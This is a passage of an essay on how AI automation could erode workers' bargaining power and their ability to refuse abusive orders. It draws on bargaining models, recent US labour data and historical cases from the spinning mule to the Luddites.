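Now a program orders the parts at half of perfect quality. The engineer can spend half their time on each of the two remaining tasks, and output rises to 1,000 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 125. If another program of the same quality finds the faults, the engineer can spend all their time on repairs, and output rises to 1,000 × ½ × ½ × 1 = 250.

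If each program costs 110, buying one leaves the company with 15 and buying both leaves it with 30, so it does better buying neither, which leaves it with 37. At a price of 100, buying one leaves it with only 25, but buying both leaves it with 50. A small fall in price therefore takes the company from automating nothing to automating two tasks out of three. Gans and Goldfarb reach the same conclusion more generally, finding that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. People who expect gradual change at their own workplace because AI is improving gradually could therefore be wrong.

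Once both programs are running, the whole output of 250 depends on the repair. This is why Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and why they think exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. But in the example one person did all three tasks. If a dispatcher had found the faults and a buyer had ordered the parts, both would have lost their jobs, and the engineer would have gained no extra time. Whether automation helps a worker depends partly on how the company divided the tasks among its staff.

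The order of the tasks matters too. If the steps AI can do are next to each other, it can do them all in one run, but if it does every other step, someone has to hand the work over and check it each time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) uses this to explain why two jobs with the same share of exposed tasks can gain very different amounts from automation, and predicts that the effect will grow as AI becomes reliable enough for longer chains.

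### How long bottlenecks last

Bottlenecks have limited the gains from computers for decades. Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that each of us now has 100 million times more transistors in a desktop computer than people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. If a permit takes nine days of calculation and one day of waiting for an official, infinitely fast computers can make the process only ten times faster. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that machines' productivity at individual tasks in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. In their preliminary results, automation helps mainly by moving work from people to these faster-improving machines, and the slowest remaining steps limit the gain.

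In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what eventually happens if AI can do every task and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure or policing. He calls other work, such as the arts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work, "supplementary" because growth can continue without more of it.

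In Restrepo's model, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. If only people could repair transformers, the number of repairs would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and the price of a repair would climb until even a very expensive machine was worth using. People still earn wages, on average higher ones than before, but nobody earns more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. The share of income that goes to labour can't exceed

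H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing power needed to do everything people do and Q is the computing power the economy has. If H is 100 and Q is 900, labour gets at most 10%. When Q reaches 9,900, labour gets at most 1%, even if no one's pay has fallen.

This is total replacement, or close to it, and Restrepo does not estimate how long it would take. But the model does suggest which work people would keep. Much of the supplementary work resembles the jobs in Borretti's imagined economy, where people earn a living but could not disrupt anything by striking. Judicial work is a more worrying example, because courts can stop a ruler, even though an economy might grow well without more judges. An economic ranking of bottlenecks is therefore a poor guide to which replacements would be politically dangerous, since work that matters little to growth can still be an important check on power.

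### Bargaining over an output of 100

A simple bargaining example shows how replacing some groups affects the rest. An owner and five organised groups of workers together produce an output of 100, but if any one of the six stays away, the output is zero. One standard way to divide the output is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it would add if the six arrived at work in a random order. The first five to arrive add nothing, and the last adds 100. Each is equally likely to be last, so each receives a sixth of the output, or about 16.7.

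The owner then gets free AI that replaces three of the groups without changing the output. Only the owner and two groups are now essential, so each gets 33.3. The displaced groups get nothing from the bargain, although taxes or shared ownership could return something to them. The remaining groups' income doubles because the other workers lost theirs.

The table follows the owner through all five replacements. Its last column, which covers something the Shapley value doesn't, assumes that the owner gives an abusive order and that each needed group independently has a 20% chance of refusing to carry it out.

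| Groups still needed | Owner's share | Share of each needed group | Labour's total share | Chance that at least one group refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 83 | 67% |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 59% |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 49% |
| 2 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 67 | 36% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | none | 0 | 0% |

Labour's total share falls slowly at first and then suddenly. Replacing the first group reduces it by about 3, while replacing the last reduces it by 50. Workers as a whole could therefore look strong until shortly before they lost all their bargaining power. The owner's gain also rises, from 3.3 for replacing the first group to 50 for the last, so the group with the most leverage is also the one the owner would pay most to automate.

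The chance of a refusal falls much earlier than labour's total pay. After three replacements, labour still receives 67 of the original 83, but the chance that anyone blocks the abusive order has dropped from 67% to 36%. Pay is therefore a bad measure of how well workers restrain an owner. The 20% chance of each group refusing is arbitrary, and it might rise or fall as the remaining groups' pay grows.

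### When being essential is not enough

The groups that are still needed gain in this example only because each group bargains as one. Suppose the engineers are the last needed group and any 10 of the 60 could keep the grid running. They get 50 if they bargain together. If each bargains alone, the Shapley value gives the owner about 84 and all 60 engineers together about 16, because the owner can usually find ten who are willing to work, even if one engineer resigns in protest.

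The formula can also exaggerate workers' power. If the grid needed all 60 engineers and each bargained alone, they would get 98 between them, because any one of them could shut it down. No workforce earns close to that. The Shapley value leaves out how long each side can go without income, and an owner with savings can usually wait longer than an engineer with a mortgage.

Displaced workers can also weaken those who are still needed by competing for their jobs. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, covers two extreme cases: bottlenecks are relatively weak if people can move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and as strong as possible if nobody can move. A clerk can't become a transformer engineer in a month, so engineers wouldn't face competition from displaced clerks for a while. But a displaced sales assistant might be able to do a receptionist's job within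 a week, so receptionists would gain little from being hard to automate.

Who owns the AI also matters. If the company's owner rents it from a single supplier and can't run the company without it, the supplier becomes another essential party. With three groups replaced, the owner, the supplier and the two remaining groups get 25 each. Labour's total is then 50 instead of 67, and the owner gains less than it would without depending on a supplier. Competition between several suppliers of equally good AI would return most of the supplier's share to the owner and the remaining groups.

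### From entry level upward

Drago and Laine call their forecast of which workers AI will replace first "pyramid replacement". Large white-collar firms have many junior staff and few senior ones. They recruit graduates every year, give them the simplest tasks and promote some of them. Once AI can do those tasks, Drago and Laine expect most firms to hire fewer people rather than dismiss their juniors at once, because the software will have faults at first and mass layoffs look bad. Promotions and resignations then shrink the bottom layer.

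Layoffs come later in this account, perhaps when a recession or a bad quarter gives managers an excuse. As AI improves, it replaces middle managers and then senior ones, until only the top executives are left. A few boards may eventually replace them with AI too. Drago and Laine describe this last stage as their most speculative. They expect unions, regulation and sceptical managers to slow the process, and they think software engineers will be more exposed than other staff of the same rank. In some industries, prestige and personal relationships may protect senior people for a long time.

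If junior workers are replaced first, workers would lose little leverage early on. A company can usually postpone training new analysts without much trouble, so a strike by trainees puts little pressure on it. The effect on senior staff would come later. Companies that stop hiring juniors produce fewer experienced people, which makes those who remain harder to replace. Senior staff could have unusual bargaining power for a decade and then retire. If AI could do their work by then, they would have no human successors who could refuse to do it.

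### What has happened to young workers

Drago and Laine's forecast implies that hiring of young people should fall before layoffs rise or older workers are affected. The best evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). *Canaries in the Coal Mine* analyses records from the American payroll company ADP, with a main sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

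Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, instead of the 110 there would have been if these jobs had kept pace with the rest. This 19% shortfall was up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

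The gap came from hiring. Young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or be dismissed, but firms hired fewer of them, as Drago and Laine had predicted for the first stage. One study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, however, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where they mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 gained slightly.

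However, the gains have not reached pay. If workers who kept exposed jobs had gained power, as in the bargaining example, their pay should have risen faster than other people's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay, and among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs. Some gains may be hidden because base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid occupations, but there is no sign yet of the doubling in the bargaining example.

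### How much of it is AI?

Several findings suggest that AI accounts for less than the full 19%. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of people with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18% to 9%. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt exposed occupations even without AI. But AI may also be replacing what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

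The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, and their relative employment started falling in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. About 13 of the 30 percentage points lost since that peak only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, because the decline continued for more than three years after the boom had worn off. In another study, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data and still found a link.

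The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers was about 13% in the payroll sample but only 2% in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update by the same economists, says the difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration and partly reflects changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The survey data also end before the most capable agents appeared. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, but the national effect could be a small fraction of the headline figure.

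A broader estimate has similar problems. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate. The researchers also attribute the gap to slower hiring. Only about 700,000 white-collar jobs have disappeared since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The 1.5 million figure assumes that the trend from 2005 to 2019 would have continued, and the researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap.

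### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for the replacement of a whole occupation, since chatbots do much the same work as their staff. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, and had never done so before in quarterly data going back to 2009.

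The comparison with other office work makes AI a more plausible cause. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment rose in step with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared. It then stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing. Still, a 5.3% fall in almost three years is small for one of the occupations most obviously at risk.

A May article in Fortune (2026) on the continuing demand for cheap offshore call-centre workers gave two reasons why AI might preserve their jobs. AI language tools make it easier for firms to hire abroad, much as an early AI translation feature on eBay raised exports by 17.5%. AI may also still be too unreliable to handle calls on its own. An offshore worker could therefore gain from the same software that displaces a worker in a rich country. The later figures from Revelio Labs show that such gains have not been large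 enough to keep global employment growing.

Where people go when they leave also affects the bargaining example. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who moved to other work reached technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money. This half is moving into work that AI may also threaten and adding to the competition for it. Few people are moving to the bottlenecks, so workers there face little extra competition.

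### Labour's share of income

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US workers in the nonfarm business sector received 52.7% of output as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all domestic income in the same quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of domestic income.

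Most of the decline in labor's share of US income happened too early for generative AI to have caused it. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the share at 66.2% in late 1960 on the nonfarm business measure, and it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said the fall began in 2001. At most a few percentage points of the decline are recent enough for AI to have contributed, and rising profits from other sources could explain those too.

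Workers are not getting poorer on average. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly pay rose by 0.7% while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Pay can grow while labour's share shrinks, as it does in Restrepo's model. Labour's share has fallen only slightly in the recent data, but that is not very reassuring, because in the bargaining example it drops by only a fifth even when the owner replaces three of the five groups.

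## Why owners and rulers have adopted or blocked labour-saving machines

Premise 3 is that those in command have reasons to replace groups that could refuse them. In the bargaining example, the owner gained most by automating the group with the most leverage. Owners have been replacing people with machines for more than two centuries, and some recorded their reasons.

### Telling the motives apart

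The electricity company's director might buy the accounts software because it costs less than employing 400 clerks, because a rival has bought it and is cutting prices, or because clerks sometimes refuse to process a disconnection. These purchases look the same to an outsider, but the motive can affect when the director buys and how much they will pay.

A director who only wants to save money will replace clerks with software when their wages rise above its price, and will hire clerks again if the software becomes more expensive. When the motive is pressure from rivals, few companies automate until one does, and then the rest rush to follow, even those with reluctant directors. The motive is more likely to be control if a company automates after a strike although wages have not changed, or knowingly keeps a machine that is worse and more expensive than the people it replaced. Private letters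 are better evidence than any of these patterns, but few survive.

Cost and control overlap because workers' refusals cost money. Suppose each of the 400 clerks costs 40,000 a year, or 16 million in total, and the software costs 18 million. On wages alone, the director should keep the clerks. But a 10% chance each year of a strike that would cost 30 million raises the clerks' expected cost to 19 million, so the director would save money by replacing people who can refuse with software.

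*Marx and the Machine* (MacKenzie, 1984), a study of Marx's account of machinery, argues that factory owners need some control over workers to make a profit, but that nothing in Marx's theory implies they will pursue it regardless of expense. Supervisors need wages, and giving skilled workers responsibility is sometimes more profitable than watching them. A head of state who fears a coup may value obedience far more than a company does, so evidence from factories could understate how much a government would spend to secure it.

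### The spinning mule

The mule was a cotton-spinning machine with hundreds of spindles on a moving carriage. In early nineteenth-century Britain, skilled men called spinners controlled the carriage. They were the best-paid workers in the mill and the most inclined to strike, and when they went on strike, everybody else had to stop working.

During a long strike in 1824, several mill owners looked for a mechanic who could make the spinning mule's carriage run by itself. Smiles writes in *Richard Roberts*, a Victorian life of the engineer they found, that they wanted to be "in some measure independent of the more refractory class of their workmen" and called on Roberts's firm three times. Roberts protested that he knew nothing about cotton spinning, but after four months' work he produced the self-acting mule, which he patented in 1825.

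That is an explicit statement of the control motive, but Smiles wrote it almost forty years later, and MacKenzie warns against taking such stories at face value. An engineers' obituary reproduced by Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, also credits the strikes. Another obituary on the same site takes the story from Smiles, so it isn't independent evidence.

In *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), Ure, an enthusiast for the factory system, complained that the more skilful a workman was, the more "self-willed and intractable" he tended to be. The book also describes a cost motive. A mill owner near Stockport expected new spinning mules to save £50 a week by replacing nearly forty men, who each earned about 25 shillings.

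When the engineer William Fairbairn's boilermakers struck in 1837, he "determined to do without them" and turned to a riveting machine. Aurich and Dittmar (2023) quote this in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* and test whether such cases were typical by comparing English patents with more than 500 strike reports in *The Times* between 1790 and 1849. Each additional report was associated with 1.2% more patents in the same industry, and with 2.3% more in textiles. The association barely changed when they allowed for current and past wages and output.

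The British Parliament legalised unions in 1824, expecting strikes to decline, but they increased. In textiles, the association between strikes and patents then became much stronger, and inventors increasingly worked on machines for jobs whose workers had not been organised. This is good evidence that conflict affected invention independently of wage levels. It doesn't show whether owners wanted control over workers or profit, because a strike costs the owner money even when wages are flat. Many patented machines also never reached a factory, and Aurich and Dittmar found no link between strikes and the top 5% of textile patents by quality.

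### What the mill owners got

The self-acting mule was slow to pay off for its makers. According to Grace's Guide, the 1825 version was unsuccessful, an improved one cost £12,000 to develop before a second patent in 1830, and Roberts's firm had recovered only £7,000 in profits by 1839. The machine also failed to end the spinners' bargaining power. The economic historian William Lazonick, whose research MacKenzie reports, found that adult men in Lancashire kept the chief spinning jobs on the new mules. They built a strong union and won standard lists of wage rates.

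Lazonick attributes the spinners' survival to the work they did besides spinning. Each spinner oversaw assistants called piecers, who rejoined broken threads, and employers found this hierarchy indispensable. Employers even preferred mules that were slightly less automatic than engineers could make them, because a careless spinner on these machines broke several hundred threads at once and lost earnings, instead of hiding tangled thread in the middle of a finished spool. Procter and Toms note that the wage lists also helped employers by protecting mills from price wars and from workers who collectively slowed down.

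The electricity company's engineers might keep their leverage in the same way if they also supervised the software. An owner can therefore have a documented wish to be rid of a group and still need it to run the machine. Some machines even strengthen the workers they were supposed to discipline. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo found in *More Power to the People* that strikes in early twentieth-century Sweden increased after electricity arrived. Workers were mostly making new demands rather than defending what they had.

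Owners can also gain control over workers without seeking it. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how early automation pushed British workers into factories with close surveillance and little autonomy, and think that AI could likewise make work worse for those who keep their jobs. Scholars dispute whether owners built factories to supervise workers. Langlois (1996), in *The Coevolution of Technology and Organization*, attributes the factory mainly to the growing volume of production. If Langlois is right, workers' loss of autonomy was largely a by-product of owners' efforts to produce and sell more cloth.

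### McCormick's moulders

In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II was fighting the moulders' union at his farm-machinery factory in Chicago. Moulders prepare the sand forms into which a foundry pours iron. During the dispute, McCormick installed pneumatic moulding machines. Winner (1986) writes in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that the machines cost an estimated $500,000 and that unskilled men using them made worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

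McCormick's own wish to "weed out the bad element among the men", which the historian Robert Ozanne found and Winner quotes, documents his motive of controlling the workers. The poor castings do not prove that motive, because the machines were new and largely untested, and an owner who hoped to save money and was disappointed would have left the same accounts.

The quarrel in the foundry was about treatment as well as money. In *Victory in the McCormick's Strike*, published in the Chicago paper *The Alarm* in April 1885, Parsons interviewed a member of the strike committee from the moulding department, who named "persecution" as the main cause of the dispute. Work on moulding machines for McCormick may have begun before McCormick lost this strike. A caption in the Wisconsin Historical Society's *International Molding Machine Company* (1940) dates the start of that work to 1884, though a caption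 typed more than fifty years later is weak evidence. Even if the date is right, McCormick could have tried a few machines to save money before buying many to defeat the union.

Critics have disputed another historical claim in Winner's essay, that the New York official Robert Moses built low bridges over his parkways to keep out buses carrying poor and black passengers. The blog post *You say tomato and I say oppression* (2006) summarises their objections that Winner had the height of the buses wrong and that the story of a racist motive came from a single assistant. The post adds that nobody had challenged the McCormick case in the same way. The McCormick case also rests on different evidence, because the quotation about the moulders comes from the owner.

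### The tomato harvester

A machine can concentrate power even if nobody intends it to. Researchers at the University of California developed a harvester that cuts tomato plants, shakes off the fruit and collects it in one pass. Crews of pickers had previously gone through each field three or four times. Winner reports that the machine saved about $5 to $7 a ton but cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

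Winner says he knows of no one who called this a plot, and two researchers who studied the controversy concluded that the developers did not want to concentrate the industry. Cost and competition are enough to explain what happened, because growers who couldn't afford the machine had to sell at a price set by those who had it.

A sudden shortage of cheap labour also led growers to adopt machines. At the end of 1964 the United States closed the bracero programme, which had brought Mexican labourers to its farms on temporary contracts. The economists Clemens, Lewis and Postel found that the closure did little to raise American farm workers' wages, partly because growers changed their methods. Machines picked only a few per cent of California's canning tomatoes in 1964 and almost all of them by the end of the decade. Pickers lost a strong source of bargaining power, which was the ability to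 strike at harvest time and leave the crop to rot.

Farm workers' lawyers sued the university for spending tax money on machines that benefited a few private interests at the expense of labourers and small farmers. The university replied that accepting this argument would end all research with any possible practical use. Neither argument depended on whether anyone had wanted to weaken the farm workers.

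### Who should control the machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. Machinists traditionally guided the tool with cranks and levers and judged the cut by hand, ear and eye, so a skilled machinist could also slow production. In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Noble asks why American industry automated this work the way it did.

In 1946 and 1947, General Electric developed record-playback, a system that recorded a machinist's movements and repeated them. In the alternative, numerical control, a programmer away from the shop floor described the part mathematically, and a computer or control unit turned the description into cutting instructions. General Electric had just been through the largest strike in its history, and Noble argues that managers saw record-playback's reliance on a machinist to make the recording as a defect.

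The strongest evidence comes from an engineer who had worked on both systems. He told Noble that numerical control placed the process "firmly in the hands of management", and asked why managers shouldn't have that control. His remark shows that at least one important participant saw management control as an advantage. Noble infers from this and other evidence that management control was decisive in the industry's choice.

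There are good technical reasons to doubt that inference. The US Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces that no machinist could cut by hand, so a machine that copied a machinist couldn't easily make them. Numerical control also let engineers change a design without recording the whole job again. Noble himself, in the later book *Forces of Production*, gives a large role to the military, universities and engineers' ideology, alongside corporations. According to the essay *David Noble*, the historian Merritt Roe Smith had criticised an earlier book of Noble's for a model "a bit too neat and dramatic", and the machine-tool argument is open to a similar complaint.

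Managers didn't get the independence from machinists they wanted. Metal bends when clamped and cutters wear down, so factories still needed experienced machinists to prevent ruined parts and expensive crashes. In the 1980s, the industrial researcher Maryellen Kelley surveyed American plants and found that machine operators wrote programs in many of them. Managers in those plants had evidently decided that using the machinists' knowledge was worth more than keeping them out of programming.

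Who paid for the machines also complicates the cost test. The military spent $62 million developing numerical control, which was at first too expensive for small private firms. If somebody else pays for most of the development, a company can gain more control over its workers without valuing that control very highly.

### When cotton planters stopped needing pickers

Cotton planters in the American South used both favours and force to keep workers. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie describe the favours in *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999). A planter might give a loyal sharecropper housing, credit, medical care, help in old age and protection from the sheriff or a white mob. This protection was valuable because local courts enforced few of black Southerners' rights. In return, the planter got a worker who needed less supervision and stayed until the harvest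 was in.

Federal welfare threatened this exchange by offering some of the same help without requiring loyalty to a planter. Alston and Ferrie argue that Southern congressmen therefore fought it, using the committee posts they had gained through long careers in a one-party region. Planters had less reason to object once machines picked the cotton. Machines harvested less than a tenth of the American crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by about 1970. Southern politicians became more willing to accept federal welfare in the 1960s, particularly where it might encourage poor people to leave.

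This account of the politicians' motives is largely an inference from incentives, timing and their behaviour in Congress. One of its best-known examples is disputed. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm and domestic workers, which suited planters, but the historian Larry DeWitt has argued that the Treasury wanted the exclusion because contributions from these workers would be hard to collect.

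Planters' reasons for buying the machines varied. Some mechanised because they had lost their workers. The economists Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu studied the great Mississippi flood of 1927, after which many black families left the flooded counties for good. Landowners tried to stop them, and when that failed they modernised their farms faster than landowners in similar counties nearby. The Mississippi planter Richard Hopson had a political reason. In a 1944 letter quoted in Nicholas Lemann's *The Promised Land* (1991), he urged his neighbours to mechanise quickly, arguing that needing fewer labourers would bring the black and white populations closer in size and make what he called the racial problem easier to handle.

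Southern landowners had used debts, vagrancy laws and violence to keep workers from leaving, and they lost that motive for coercion once machines could do the work. But the change also made workers easier to punish, because planters no longer needed every hand at harvest. In 1962 a Mississippi landowner evicted Fannie Lou Hamer, who had worked on his plantation for 18 years, after she tried to register to vote. That winter, officials in Leflore County withdrew from a federal programme that fed thousands of poor residents, while activists were registering black voters there.

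As expected from the earlier argument about forced labour, black Southerners became freer to leave and easier to abandon. Much of their later protection came from federal law and from black voters who had already moved to Northern cities, where they had more political influence than they ever had as pickers.

### Rulers who refused machines

Rulers have often blocked labour-saving machines, which seems to count against premise 3. The usual example is William Lee's stocking frame, a knitting machine for which Elizabeth I refused a patent in about 1589. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the refusal to fear that unemployed knitters would cause unrest and threaten her rule. The remark attributed to her, that the machine would make her subjects beggars, comes from histories written long after her death. Her motive is therefore inferred, though concern about unemployment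 was common in Tudor policy.

The evidence is better for nineteenth-century Russia, where officials kept machines out because they were concerned about control. In 1849 the government restricted new factories in Moscow and banned new spinning mills and iron foundries there. The city's military governor had warned that factories would bring together rootless people who would readily join any disturbance.

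In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers may block a technology that would make their country richer if it would also make them easier to replace. Suppose a ruler receives 100 a year and has a 90% chance of staying in power, for an expected income of 90. Railways and factories would raise the income to 120 but cut the chance of staying in power to 70%. The expected income would fall to 84, so the ruler would do better to block them.

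A secure ruler whose chance of keeping power fell only from 99% to 95% would still gain, because the expected value would rise from 99 to 114. A ruler with strong rivals may also do better by adopting the machines, because falling behind is dangerous too. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expect the most resistance from rulers in between, who are safe enough to keep power without new technology but could lose power if they adopted it.

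Factories brought workers together and made rulers dependent on them. AI that replaces guards or clerks can do the reverse. If it raised a ruler's income from 100 to 120 and the chance of staying in power from 90% to 95%, expected income would rise from 90 to 114, with no trade-off between income and security. Even with the same goals, the tsar's officials would refuse the factory and a modern autocrat would buy the AI. Rulers would still have reason to hesitate, as Elizabeth did, if the displaced people could riot.

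Sometimes the powerful accepted one machine and suppressed another that did the same job. Medieval lords made tenants pay to grind their grain at the lord's water mill, and confiscated the hand mills they used at home. The historian Marc Bloch describes how the monks of St Albans paved a floor of their abbey with the confiscated millstones. The lords wanted revenue, but to collect it they had to control who could own a mill.

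The British crown had often protected craftsmen from machines, partly because it feared unrest, according to *The Technology Trap* (2019) by the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey. But by 1769 Parliament had made wrecking certain machines punishable by death, and it later sent troops against the Luddites. Frey attributes the change partly to the growing political influence of merchants and manufacturers, and partly to competition with other countries. After rioters destroyed cotton machinery in Lancashire in 1779, local magistrates resolved that getting rid of the machines would only move them abroad. A government facing such competition may welcome a machine even if it dislikes the consequences at home.

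### What the people deploying AI say

AI executives and the companies that buy their products talk mostly about cost and competition. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes them without naming the speakers. One AI chief executive wrote that AI tools are "fundamentally labor replacing", and another said that jobs will "definitely" disappear. Butterick is a lawyer suing several AI companies and chose quotations that support a case against them, but executives who sell software have an obvious reason to advertise savings on wages.

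Competition also pushes owners to adopt labour-saving machines. In early 2026, a technology company's chief executive laid off 40% of the staff and attributed the decision to AI, and the share price rose by nearly 25%. Butterick argues that employers now have strong incentives to cut jobs and spend more on AI before their competitors do, whether or not the software is ready. Even a director who liked the clerks would then face pressure from shareholders to replace them.

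Investors may also be subsidizing AI, as the Air Force subsidized machine tools. Butterick cites an estimate of $700 billion for AI capital spending in 2026. If investors bear part of the cost of automation, employers can replace people who might refuse orders without paying the full price themselves. Even a weak preference for obedient software could then lead them to automate.

Owners less often say openly that they want machines in order to control workers. In late 2024 the start-up Artisan advertised its AI sales agents on San Francisco billboards, promising that they "won't complain about work-life balance". The campaign was designed to cause outrage, so it is poor evidence of why customers bought the product. Another of Butterick's unnamed AI chief executives said that democracy's balance of power depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value", and found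 the loss of that leverage frightening. The executive may still help cause that loss, but foreseeing and regretting it is different from wanting it.

If executives don't mention unions when explaining why they automate, that is only weak evidence that unions weren't a reason. Historians learned of McCormick's aims from private papers, and a modern executive has both legal and public-relations reasons not to put such a motive in writing. In the United States, for example, an employer that automates jobs to punish workers for organising may be breaking labour law.

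Companies' behaviour is more informative, and so far it suggests that private companies mainly want to cut costs. The workers whom AI seems to have affected first, young people in exposed office jobs and call-centre staff, had little power to resist their employers. If companies had mainly wanted control, they should have started with workers who were better able to resist, although they may not have had software good enough to replace them. Better evidence would come from comparing companies before and after strikes or union drives, as Aurich and Dittmar did for patents, or from finding employers that kept AI systems they knew to be worse and more expensive than their staff.

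Governments have more reason than companies to pay for obedience, and there is some evidence that they do. Economists studying Chinese procurement found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after episodes of unrest.

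## What happened when displaced workers fought back

Premise 4 is that displaced groups cannot stop or reverse their own loss of power. Governments that buy facial-recognition software after a riot evidently think they might be able to. Workers threatened by machines have rioted, petitioned, struck and bargained for more than two centuries, and they have sometimes won. Their success depended largely on whether anyone still needed them when they began to resist.

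### The Luddites

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England smashed machines in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. They did not oppose machinery in general. Randall (2006) explains in *'Engines of Mischief'* that the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire wanted their old piece rates back, and mostly attacked the wide frames on which less skilled workers made cheap stockings from cut cloth. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, faced a machine that would eliminate their trade. Weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked steam-powered looms. Binfield (2004) adds that workers broke machines to put pressure on employers because their workplaces were too scattered for large strikes to be practical.

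For some months this worked. Nottingham employers twice agreed to better rates, though they could not make their cheaper competitors follow. By April 1812 most of the small Yorkshire workshops with shearing frames had taken them down or lost them to the Luddites. But the big mills held out. At Rawfolds, the owner and some soldiers fired on the attackers from behind a stone barricade, and two of the wounded died. As long as such mills kept running, the small workshops would have to bring the machines back or go out of business.

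The government eventually sent about 13,000 troops against the Luddites, according to EBSCO. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and one supporter of the bill said that peace would be "cheaply purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". The authorities executed 17 men the following year, according to The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* The knitters also tried lawful means, gathering more than 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

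The attacks stopped partly because of repression, but Binfield also credits some concessions on wages, cheaper food and the lifting of wartime trade restrictions. The Luddites had popular support. Nottingham's authorities offered £2,000 for information and got almost none, and the dead at one Lancashire mill included miners, a baker and a glazier, whose jobs the looms did not threaten. But the croppers could withhold their labour only from employers who were already replacing it, and most Luddites could not vote against the government.

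### Did threshing machines cause the Swing riots?

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began the largest wave of unrest in English history. They burned hayricks, demanded money and destroyed threshing machines, often after sending a threatening letter signed in the name of the mythical Captain Swing. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, had supplied up to half of a labourer's winter income. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold.

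In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a machine, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines listed in official farming surveys. They compared the locations of these machines with records of more than 3,000 incidents across 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in those without.

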